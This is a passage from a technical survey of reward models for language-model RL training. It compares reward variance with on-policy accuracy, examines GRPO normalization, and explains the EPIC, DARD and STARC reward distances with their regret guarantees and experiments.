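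On-policy accuracy correlates negatively with the policy's gain because the comparison includes the flattened model, which is perfectly accurate but trained its policy slowly. The reported rank correlations imply that this policy gained less than the policies trained with four of the five fitted models. Among those five models alone, the rank correlation between on-policy accuracy and gain is 0.6.

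Reward variance puts those five in the same order as on-policy accuracy does, so it has the same rank correlation. The two properties have a Pearson correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from the fitted models which one matters. Only the flattened model separates them, and nobody would build such a model in practice. With six points, the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation is also wide, from about 0.07 to 0.98.

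Four further versions of the experiment used the smaller Pythia-1B.

| Pearson correlation with gain in gold reward | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

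Variance alone was a much weaker predictor here, but the combination remained a strong one in three of the four. In the last version, the five fitted models had similar variances, from 0.69 to 0.76, so variance could predict little. Variance predicted the gain in *proxy* reward better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98 across all five versions.

The advantage of high variance is also temporary. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levels off sooner when the policy is trained on a proxy, and it may fall because of overoptimization. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also generally reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. A developer who can train for longer therefore has less reason to accept lower accuracy to get higher variance.

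### Public reward models on six starting policies

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies on four public reward models for two epochs each. They had fine-tuned four of the policies on UltraFeedback, starting from Pythia-1B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. The other two were Meta's Instruct versions of the two Llama models. The table gives the gain in gold reward.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B |
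|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 | 0.173 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.091 |

The best reward model varies with the starting policy, which fits the third theorem and the finding by Malik and colleagues that a shared base model helps under PPO. But the evidence is modest, because GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did best for all three larger policies and some of the gaps are within the variation between runs.

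Of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and training on it always raised its own proxy reward the most. It came last or second to last on gold reward because it was also the least accurate, at 64% to 68% on-policy. Across the four models, the gain in gold reward had a zero or negative rank correlation with variance for every policy, and a positive one with on-policy accuracy, from 0.4 to 0.95. Four reward models per policy is a very small sample, but on-policy accuracy was the better guide for choosing among these real reward models. Variance matters most when it is very low, which was not the case for any of the four.

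### Does dividing by the spread remove the effect?

GRPO, unlike RLOO, divides score differences by the group's standard deviation. This should help when the variance is low, but how much depends on why it is low.

If one factor has shrunk all the scores for a prompt, the division cancels it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a problem, because GRPO discards the prompt-specific multipliers that the paper's method applies to right-or-wrong rewards. For the flattened model, the cancellation would help, because its normalized scores would match the gold reward's. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, only the sign of the score difference survives. All perfectly accurate reward models would then give identical updates. GRPO would also correct the bunched proxy's scores in most cases,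 because 99.2% of groups of eight do not contain answer 0, and in those groups its normalized scores are the same as the true reward's.

The division helps less when the variance is low because good answers are rare. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and √(p(1 − p)) with it. The division therefore raises the weight of a question with p = 0.01 from 4% to 20% of the weight of one with p = 0.5. But in a group of eight, all the answers to the harder question are wrong 92% of the time, so there is no signal to enlarge.

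Dividing by a small spread also enlarges errors. If a reward model's scores for a prompt differ mainly because of noise, GRPO scales that noise up to the same size as a real difference in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error of GRPO's gradient estimate grows in proportion to 1/variance, other things being equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) got better results without the division in experiments with dense, noisy rewards, but removing it made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. The flattened model is an unusually easy case because its tiny score differences reflect the gold reward exactly. A fitted reward model is more likely to rank two answers in the wrong order when their scores are close.

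Ge and Liang (2026) prove in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that, under mild conditions, the division speeds up convergence compared with plain REINFORCE. The benefit depends on prompts differing from one another. With 7-billion-parameter models, they found no statistically significant difference between normalization schemes.

Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the four public reward models and the three policies of about 1 billion parameters, so they did not test whether it speeds up training with the flattened model. Training with RM-Gemma-2B again raised its proxy reward the most for all three policies. This does not prove that the policy changed faster, because a wider spread of scores makes the same change in the policy look larger on the proxy's scale. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance but raised Pythia-1B's gold reward the most, by 0.131 against 0.067 to 0.101 for the others.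 For the fine-tuned Llama policy, all four gold reward gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, too close to rank. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was narrowly ahead for the Instruct policy. The choice of reward model still mattered for some policies under GRPO, but higher variance did not predict a higher gold reward.

Developers could also try to raise the variance directly. Multiplying every score by a constant also enlarges the noise, and it did not change the pattern of results in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, instead move the scores within a group as far apart as possible without changing their mean, leaving the allowed range or reversing the order of any pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, four equally likely answers with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would get 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the method creates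 ties. They report faster training than with ordinary GRPO. If GRPO still divides by the standard deviation afterwards, that cancels the increase in variance, so the improvement must come from the new pattern of scores.

A policy trained with GRPO can also settle on mediocre answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. With a reward of 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise, it could learn both. When the two constraints were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

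## How do EPIC and DARD compare two reward functions?

A distance between reward functions compares the proxy's scores with the true reward's directly, instead of looking only at their order or their spread.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the average size of the differences between two reward functions' values can overstate or understate how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes nearly every value but none of the best policies. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions with almost identical values that rank all policies in opposite orders.

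### Potential shaping

There is a less obvious way to change a reward's numbers without changing which policies are best. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and add this to the reward for each move from s to a next state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. This is potential shaping, which designers use to make a reward easier to learn from, for instance by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal as well as for reaching it.

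Suppose an agent can be in state A or state B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in B. Let γ be 0.9, Φ(A) be 0 and Φ(B) be 10.

| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Either reward after canonicalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 | −0.5 |

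The shaped reward is 10 for moving to B and 0 for staying there. But an agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there gets a total of 10 under both rewards: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … under the true reward, and 10 + 0 + 0 + … under the shaped one. If the agent starts in B, every policy's total is 10 lower under the shaped reward. In general, the shaping terms along the agent's path cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The policy doesn't affect s₀, so shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies.

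Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policies, and that no other added term does so without further assumptions about the environment. They traced some well-known bugs in hand-designed rewards to added terms that were not potential shaping. In the two-state example, a designer might give the bonus of 9 for moving from A to B but forget to subtract the penalty for moving back. Going back and forth forever would then earn about 53, compared with 19 for moving to B and staying.

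Shaping can still change how a policy learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of each action's value. A distance that ignores shaping therefore can't predict how long training will take.

### EPIC step by step

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both shaping and scale. The first step, canonicalization, rewrites each reward function in a standard form:

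C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lower-case letters denote the state, action and next state of the transition being scored. The capitals S and S′ are independent random draws from a chosen distribution over states, and A is a random draw from a chosen distribution over actions.

E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving s. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for the transition and this average both fall by 1, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term that starts from s′ cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

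If both states in the two-state example are equally likely, the shaped reward averages 5 over moves from A, −5 over moves from B, and 0 overall. The reward for moving from A to B then becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. Under the true reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the reward for the same move becomes 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. The adjusted rewards also agree on the other moves.

The second step measures the Pearson distance between the canonicalized rewards:

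D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is their Pearson correlation over a set of transitions drawn from the coverage distribution, which the experimenter also chooses. Correlation is unaffected by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, so D ignores scale. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposite ones, and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Without canonicalization, the true and shaped rewards in the two-state example would be 0.38 apart. With it, they are 0 apart.

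An exact calculation needs the reward for every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes. In larger environments, experimenters estimate the averages and the correlation from samples.

EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality, so a proxy can be compared with a stand-in, such as a gold reward, when the true reward is hard to query. If the stand-in has been shown to be within ε of the true reward, the proxy's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε.

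### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for the proxy:

Regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward. K describes coverage: at no time step may the optimal policy for either reward make any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. The proof has four steps:

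1. Canonicalize both rewards and divide each by its root mean square. Their average gap over the coverage distribution is then at most 2D.
2. Along the path of either optimal policy, the average gap can be at most K times larger, or 2KD per step. The discounted total is at most 2KD/(1 − γ).
3. Switching from one optimal policy to the other can incur this gap twice, for a total of 4KD/(1 − γ).
4. Converting back to the original units multiplies the result by at most 4‖R‖₂, because canonicalization can at most quadruple the root mean square.

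The regret therefore goes to zero as the distance does, in any environment where K is finite. But low regret doesn't imply a small distance. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same, so regret is zero however far apart the rewards are.

The bound covers only fully optimal policies, so it does not apply when a KL penalty or early stopping keeps the policy from becoming fully optimal. Skalse and colleagues add that some of the theory no longer holds when the two steps of EPIC use different distributions. They also prove that EPIC fails a stricter test that measures regret as a share of the attainable range.

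### EPIC against trained policies

Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a three-by-three grid. Both lead to the same best route as long as every move succeeds, so training a policy on each would have made them look equivalent. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27, because one has a much heavier penalty next to the route. An agent that might slip should take a detour to avoid that penalty.

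EPIC can also be fast. In a simple task where the agent moves along a line to reach a target, roughly estimating the EPIC distance for 25 pairs of rewards took 17 seconds. Training policies with PPO would have taken about four hours. A simpler method, which correlates the total reward per episode, gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards because shaping adds a different amount for each starting position.

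The main experiment used a maze in which the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in four ways: by regression on the true reward's values, from preferences between short paths, and with two versions of AIRL, a method that infers a reward from expert demonstrations. They also built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. They trained nine policies on each reward and scored them with the true reward. A second maze had the wall in a different place.

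| Reward | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, expert moves | EPIC distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
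| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, the two learned rewards with small distances from the true reward produced good policies, and the two with large distances did not. Because the gap between these groups is so clear, the experiment gives little evidence that EPIC can choose between decent candidates. In the second maze, the policy trained on the reward learned from preferences even did better than the one trained on the true reward, whose distance is 0 by definition.

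How well the AIRL rewards worked also depended on the policy. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. But the same rewards failed when Gleave and colleagues used them to train new policies from scratch. The researchers suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions the first policies made, but not for those of the new policies.

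### One step and ten answers

For a language model that answers a single prompt, nothing follows the answer, so the terms with γ disappear. For a prompt x and an answer y, canonicalization becomes

C(R)(x, y) = R(x, y) − E[R(x, A)]

where A is now a randomly drawn answer to the same prompt. EPIC therefore subtracts each prompt's average score and then correlates what is left.

The subtraction matters when there are several prompts. Suppose the true rewards of two answers are 0 and 1 on one prompt, and 10 and 11 on another. A proxy that swaps the scores within each prompt always prefers the worse answer. But both functions give the second prompt much higher scores, so the raw scores have a correlation of 0.98, which would give a distance of only 0.10. After centering, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

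With only one prompt, centering makes no difference, because correlation already subtracts the mean. The table compares three proxy rewards with the true reward on the ten answers. The original proxy overrates only answer 0, the worst. The bunched proxy ranks every answer correctly but gives answers 1 to 9 nearly equal scores. The reversed proxy ranks the best answer, answer 9, first but puts the other nine in reverse order.

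| | Original proxy | Bunched proxy | Reversed proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance, all answers equally weighted | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| EPIC distance, weighted by the reference policy | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Regret after full optimization | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When all ten answers count equally, the one large error reduces the original proxy's correlation with the true reward to 0.01 and puts its distance at 0.70, about the same as an unrelated reward. When the reference policy sets the weights, answer 0 gets only 0.1% of the weight, so the correlation rises to 0.98 and the distance falls to 0.11. The original proxy then looks by far the best of the three, although it is the only one that ruins a fully optimized policy.

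The regret bound still holds but is too loose to be useful here. The proxy's optimal policy always gives answer 0, so K is 10 with equal weights and 1,000 with the reference policy's weights. The bounds are about 67 and 1,090, respectively, but regret cannot exceed 1. Even with equal weights, the distance would have to fall to about 0.001 to guarantee regret below 0.1.

EPIC distance doesn't depend on a reward's scale, which can also mislead when training uses a KL penalty. The true reward divided by 1,000 has an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward. But at β = 0.1, training on the scaled-down reward would leave the policy's mean true reward at 0.556, almost where it started, while training on the true reward would bring it to 0.946.

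### Choosing the coverage distribution

Mirage, like the original proxy, gives a high score to something bad that the sampled data rarely include. Random moves seldom reach the spot that Mirage overrates, and expert moves almost never do, so EPIC placed Mirage closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. The mixture, which switches between random and expert moves, gets around the wall and then strays from the goal, and with those data Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

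Gleave and colleagues recommend using data that broadly cover plausible transitions. Data that are too narrow can also make a good reward look bad. When they confined the random moves to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward had a distance of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the worse of the two AIRL rewards.

For a language model, answers from the reference policy alone are too narrow a sample. The test set should also include answers that the proxy scores highly, since training will make those more common. In the ten-answer case, drawing half the sample from the reference policy and half from a policy fully optimized for the original proxy raises the distance from 0.11 to 0.90. But finding high-scoring answers takes either a training run or a very large best-of-n sample, which uses some of the compute that a distance is meant to save.

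### What DARD changes

Broad coverage causes a problem when the reward function is learned. EPIC's averages pair states independently, so they include impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward was not trained on such transitions, so its scores for them are arbitrary, and canonicalization mixes those scores into the scores of real transitions.

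Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions deliberately, because they might become possible in another environment. Wulfe and colleagues instead assume that the environment will stay much the same. Their measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the Pearson distance but changes the canonicalization:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

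S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s by taking action A, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Both come from a model of the environment, which may be learned. The last term can still pair states that don't follow one another, but those states are close together, so the transition is at least nearly possible. The shaping terms cancel as before.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm must reach a target. They sampled transitions with random actions and trained a policy on each reward in five separate runs.

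| Reward | EPIC, Balls | DARD, Balls | True return, Balls | EPIC, Reacher | DARD, Reacher | True return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression on shuffled transitions | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
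| Regression on real transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The noisy reward differs from the shaped reward only on impossible transitions and trains equally good policies, but in Bouncing Balls its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.642. The two regression rewards are further evidence that impossible transitions can inflate EPIC distance. Training on shuffled transitions, which include impossible ones, reduces the distance in Bouncing Balls from 0.690 to 0.014 but barely changes the policy. The effect may be smaller for other learned rewards, because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the reward model in this environment inputs that behave badly on impossible transitions.

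In Reacher, EPIC placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than it placed the regression reward, although the policy trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD got the order right, but its distances were close together (0.050 for the regression reward and 0.064 for the preference reward) despite the large gap in return. Ordering two rewards correctly is also weak evidence, and each environment had only two realistic learned rewards, so Wulfe and colleagues also generated 128 random rewards for Reacher. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns, but there were outliers, some from rewards that were hard to optimize.

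In Bouncing Balls, the policy trained on the shaped true reward earned 25% more than the one trained on the true reward, although the EPIC and DARD distances between these rewards are both 0. Neither distance accounts for how easy a reward is to learn from.

DARD did badly in the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used. With random moves, it put a regression reward at a distance of 0.195 from the true reward, while EPIC put it at 0.015. Each step in the maze is so short that neighboring transitions have almost the same true reward. DARD compares each transition with its neighbors, which removes most of the real signal and leaves the learned reward's noise. When Wulfe and colleagues made each step five times longer, DARD's distance fell to 0.016. They also explain that impossible transitions had done EPIC little harm in this maze because the true reward ignores the next state and the learned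 rewards mostly did too.

DARD can fail to detect a difference between two rewards if its model of the environment is poor. For example, if a model of road traffic never predicts collisions and the sampled data contain none, DARD may treat two driving rewards as equivalent when they differ only in how they score collisions. When Wulfe and colleagues replaced the accurate models with learned ones, most distances hardly changed. The exception was Reacher with expert moves, where the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 because the learned model made errors near the target.

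Wulfe and colleagues prove that DARD is unaffected by shaping and satisfies the triangle inequality, but they give no regret bound, so even a very small DARD distance does not guarantee anything about the trained policy. For single-prompt answers, DARD's canonicalization is the same as EPIC's because there are no later steps, so the original proxy's distances remain 0.70 and 0.11.

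## What does STARC guarantee, and does it track regret better?

EPIC and DARD are unaffected by potential shaping and changes in scale, neither of which alters how a reward function ranks policies. But they are affected by a third change that also preserves the ranking. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to be unaffected by all three.

### When two rewards rank every policy alike

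Suppose an agent chooses left or right at every step, and a fair coin flip then determines whether the next state is heads or tails. The agent gets a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. Whichever it chooses, heads adds 100 and tails subtracts 100. The agent can't influence the coin, and the coin's rewards average zero, so only the reward for choosing left affects how policies compare. Swapping the rewards for heads and tails changes every reward the agent receives but no policy's expected reward.

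This kind of change is called redistribution. It moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)], with S′ drawn from the environment

Impossible transitions have probability zero and don't affect the average, so changing their rewards also counts as redistribution.

STARC is based on an earlier theorem that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution.

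In the coin example, the EPIC distance between the original reward function and the one with swapped rewards is almost 1, as if they were opposites. Another reward function keeps the original coin rewards but gives the 1 for choosing right instead of left. It reverses the original's ranking of all policies, yet its EPIC distance from the original is only 0.005. DARD gives the same two distances because every transition in this environment is possible.

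### Building a STARC metric

STARC is a family of metrics that all follow the same three steps. The first is canonicalization, for which Skalse and colleagues suggest a value-adjusted formula:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onward under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. The result is the average advantage of taking action a once and then returning to the fixed policy, over following it throughout. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. The value terms remove shaping, because adding a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s).

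In the coin example, the result is 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, even if the coin payments are swapped. If choosing right earns the 1 instead, the signs are reversed.

The next step divides the canonicalized reward by its norm, which removes differences in scale. This can be any norm, such as L1 (the sum of the absolute values) or L2 (the square root of the sum of squares). If the canonicalized reward is zero everywhere, it stays unchanged.

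The last step measures the distance between the two results, again with a norm the experimenter chooses. If both steps use the L2 norm, the distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way, 2 for exact opposites, and about 1.41 for unrelated rewards. The distance is 0 between the two versions of the coin payments and 2 between paying for left and paying for right.

### Soundness and completeness

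Let J be the expected true reward and Ĵ the expected proxy reward. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions R and R̂ and all policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂)

If training moves a policy from π₁ to π₂ without lowering the proxy reward, the true reward can fall by at most U · d, as a share of its attainable range. The bound holds whether training stops early or fully optimizes the proxy.

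A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for all R and R̂, some pair of policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) has

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂)

The worst-case regret is the largest possible loss of this kind, divided by the range. If a distance is both sound and complete, the worst-case regret lies between L · d and U · d, so it is small exactly when the distance d is small. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions.

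The proof has a geometric interpretation. Each policy can be described by how often it makes each transition, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of frequencies, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. If the true and proxy rewards point in different directions, some change in the frequencies leaves the proxy reward unchanged but lowers the true reward. The loss grows with the angle between the directions, and every STARC metric measures that angle up to constant factors.

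Any two sound and complete distances, d₁ and d₂, are therefore also equal up to constant factors. Worst-case regret is at least L₁ · d₁ and at most U₂ · d₂ for some positive constants L₁ and U₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂, and the same argument holds with d₁ and d₂ swapped. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no one should expect to improve on STARC substantially. But the constants can be large, and two distances that are within a factor of 10 of each other can still rank two reward models differently by closeness to the true reward.

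### Why EPIC's regret bound does not make it sound

EPIC does have a regret bound, but the bound is proportional to the root mean square of the true reward instead of the attainable range. In the coin example the root mean square is about 100, nearly all of it from coin payments that no policy can influence. If the proxy pays the 1 for right instead of left, EPIC's bound on the regret is

16 · 2 · 100 · 0.005 / (1 − γ) = 16 / (1 − γ)

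where the 2 is the coverage factor K. The policy optimized for this proxy always chooses right and loses 1 per step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ). The bound therefore holds, but 1/(1 − γ) is also the entire difference between the best and worst policies. Raising the coin payments to a million would shrink the EPIC distance to 0.0000005 without reducing the loss.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment. In a deterministic environment, large rewards on impossible transitions can have the same effect as the coin. STARC avoids the problem because, after its canonicalization, a reward function can be large only if policies differ in how much reward they earn.

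DARD isn't complete either. The STARC paper gives an example in which the agent visits three states in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions can still have a positive DARD distance there. DARD's canonicalization also subtracts a term that depends on both s and s′. Subtracting this term is not a form of shaping, so the canonicalized reward may not rank policies the same way as the original.

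### Correlation with regret in random environments

To test these distances, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and 16 pairs of random reward functions. Because two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, the researchers moved from one reward in each pair to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons. They calculated regret by finding the optimal policy for each of the two rewards being compared, measuring how much return it lost under the other reward as a share of the attainable range, and averaging the two losses.

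The experiments covered nearly every combination of six canonicalizations, seven normalization options (including none) and six norms for the final distance. The table shows the correlation with regret for five of the canonicalizations.

| Canonicalization | L2 norm in both steps | Best norms | Worst norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
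| Value-adjusted, without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| Value-adjusted (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

(The last two columns leave out versions that skip normalization, which all did badly.)

With the L2 norm, STARC was clearly ahead in tracking regret, and it beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. But DARD with its best norms did slightly better than STARC with L2, and the highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that isn't a STARC metric. That distance weights each transition by its probability, which removes impossible transitions and probably has much of the same effect as averaging over next states. STARC's more dependable advantage is that a poor choice of norms hurts it much less.

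The test conditions also favored STARC. Each action could lead to only about 5 of the 32 states, so about 84% of the transitions practically never happened, but EPIC weighted them the same as the rest. Moving gradually from one reward to the other probably raised the correlations for all the distances, since regret and any reasonable distance both tend to grow along the way. Because the experiment compared only optimal policies, it didn't test the worst-case guarantee.

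### Estimating the distance in larger environments

In a large environment, the value function V and the norms have to be estimated from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this in Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task. They trained a small neural network to predict the values under random actions, then estimated the distance from the true reward to four other reward functions.

| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated STARC distance |
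|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. The researchers suggest that noise inflates the estimates because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors can't cancel. An estimate of 0.90 could therefore come from a perfect reward or from one whose correlation with the true reward is 0.6 after canonicalization. Developers could still use such estimates to rank reward models that are far apart, but not to calculate the regret bound.

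*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* argues that estimating values can take about as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances are meant to avoid. The objection is fair for large environments, although STARC needs the values of only one fixed policy, and the experimenter can choose one that is easy to evaluate.

It is also unclear how well any of these distances predicts results for realistic rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines methods that revise a reward function over several rounds to train better policies. The EPIC distance to a reference reward had almost no correlation with the benchmark score (−0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on a set of simulated MuJoCo tasks). The trained policies improved even though the rewards came no closer to the reference. The distances covered only transitions made by a competent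 policy, so they may have missed important errors on other transitions. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with STARC.

### Misspecified reward learning

STARC has been more useful in theoretical work, particularly on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behavior. This requires an assumption about how the agent's policy follows from its reward, called a behavioral model. A common one is that the agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes.

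In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the behavioral model is slightly wrong. They measured this distance with a STARC metric, halved so that 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.71 means no relationship. EPIC was unsuitable because redistribution does not change behavior under the standard behavioral models but can produce EPIC distances close to 1. With EPIC, even a perfect behavioral model would therefore appear to allow very large errors in the inferred reward.

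They found that the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong. Suppose an agent can go from a starting state to its destination directly or through a middle state, and we add 0.9x to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract x from the reward for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, so the agent behaves as before. With a discount factor of 0.91, the route through the middle state loses 0.01x. Since x can be any size, this loss can outweigh everything else in the reward.

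The same holds for a slightly wrong model of the environment. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right might move straight right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, so both average 1. If each function reverses the signs for the matching moves to the left, the two produce identical behavior on the slippery grid. But they rank policies in opposite orders on a grid where the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

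Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Two agents with opposite but very weak preferences both behave almost at random, so a slight error in measuring their behavior can reverse the inferred reward. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward large without making the preferences stronger. However, a wrong assumption about how often the agent makes mistakes doesn't harm the inferred ranking.

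These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. A method that favors simple reward functions might never infer one with huge rewards that cancel out, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that STARC is a demanding standard and that weaker guarantees may be possible. The theorems also concern rewards inferred from behavior, so they don't apply directly to reward models fitted to pairwise preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to the ambiguity that remains when the behavioral model is exactly right.

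### The ten answers again

When a language model answers a single prompt, there is no next state over which to redistribute reward, so canonicalization only subtracts the average score. With the L2 norm and the same weights, the STARC distance is then twice the EPIC distance, and STARC's advantages over EPIC disappear.

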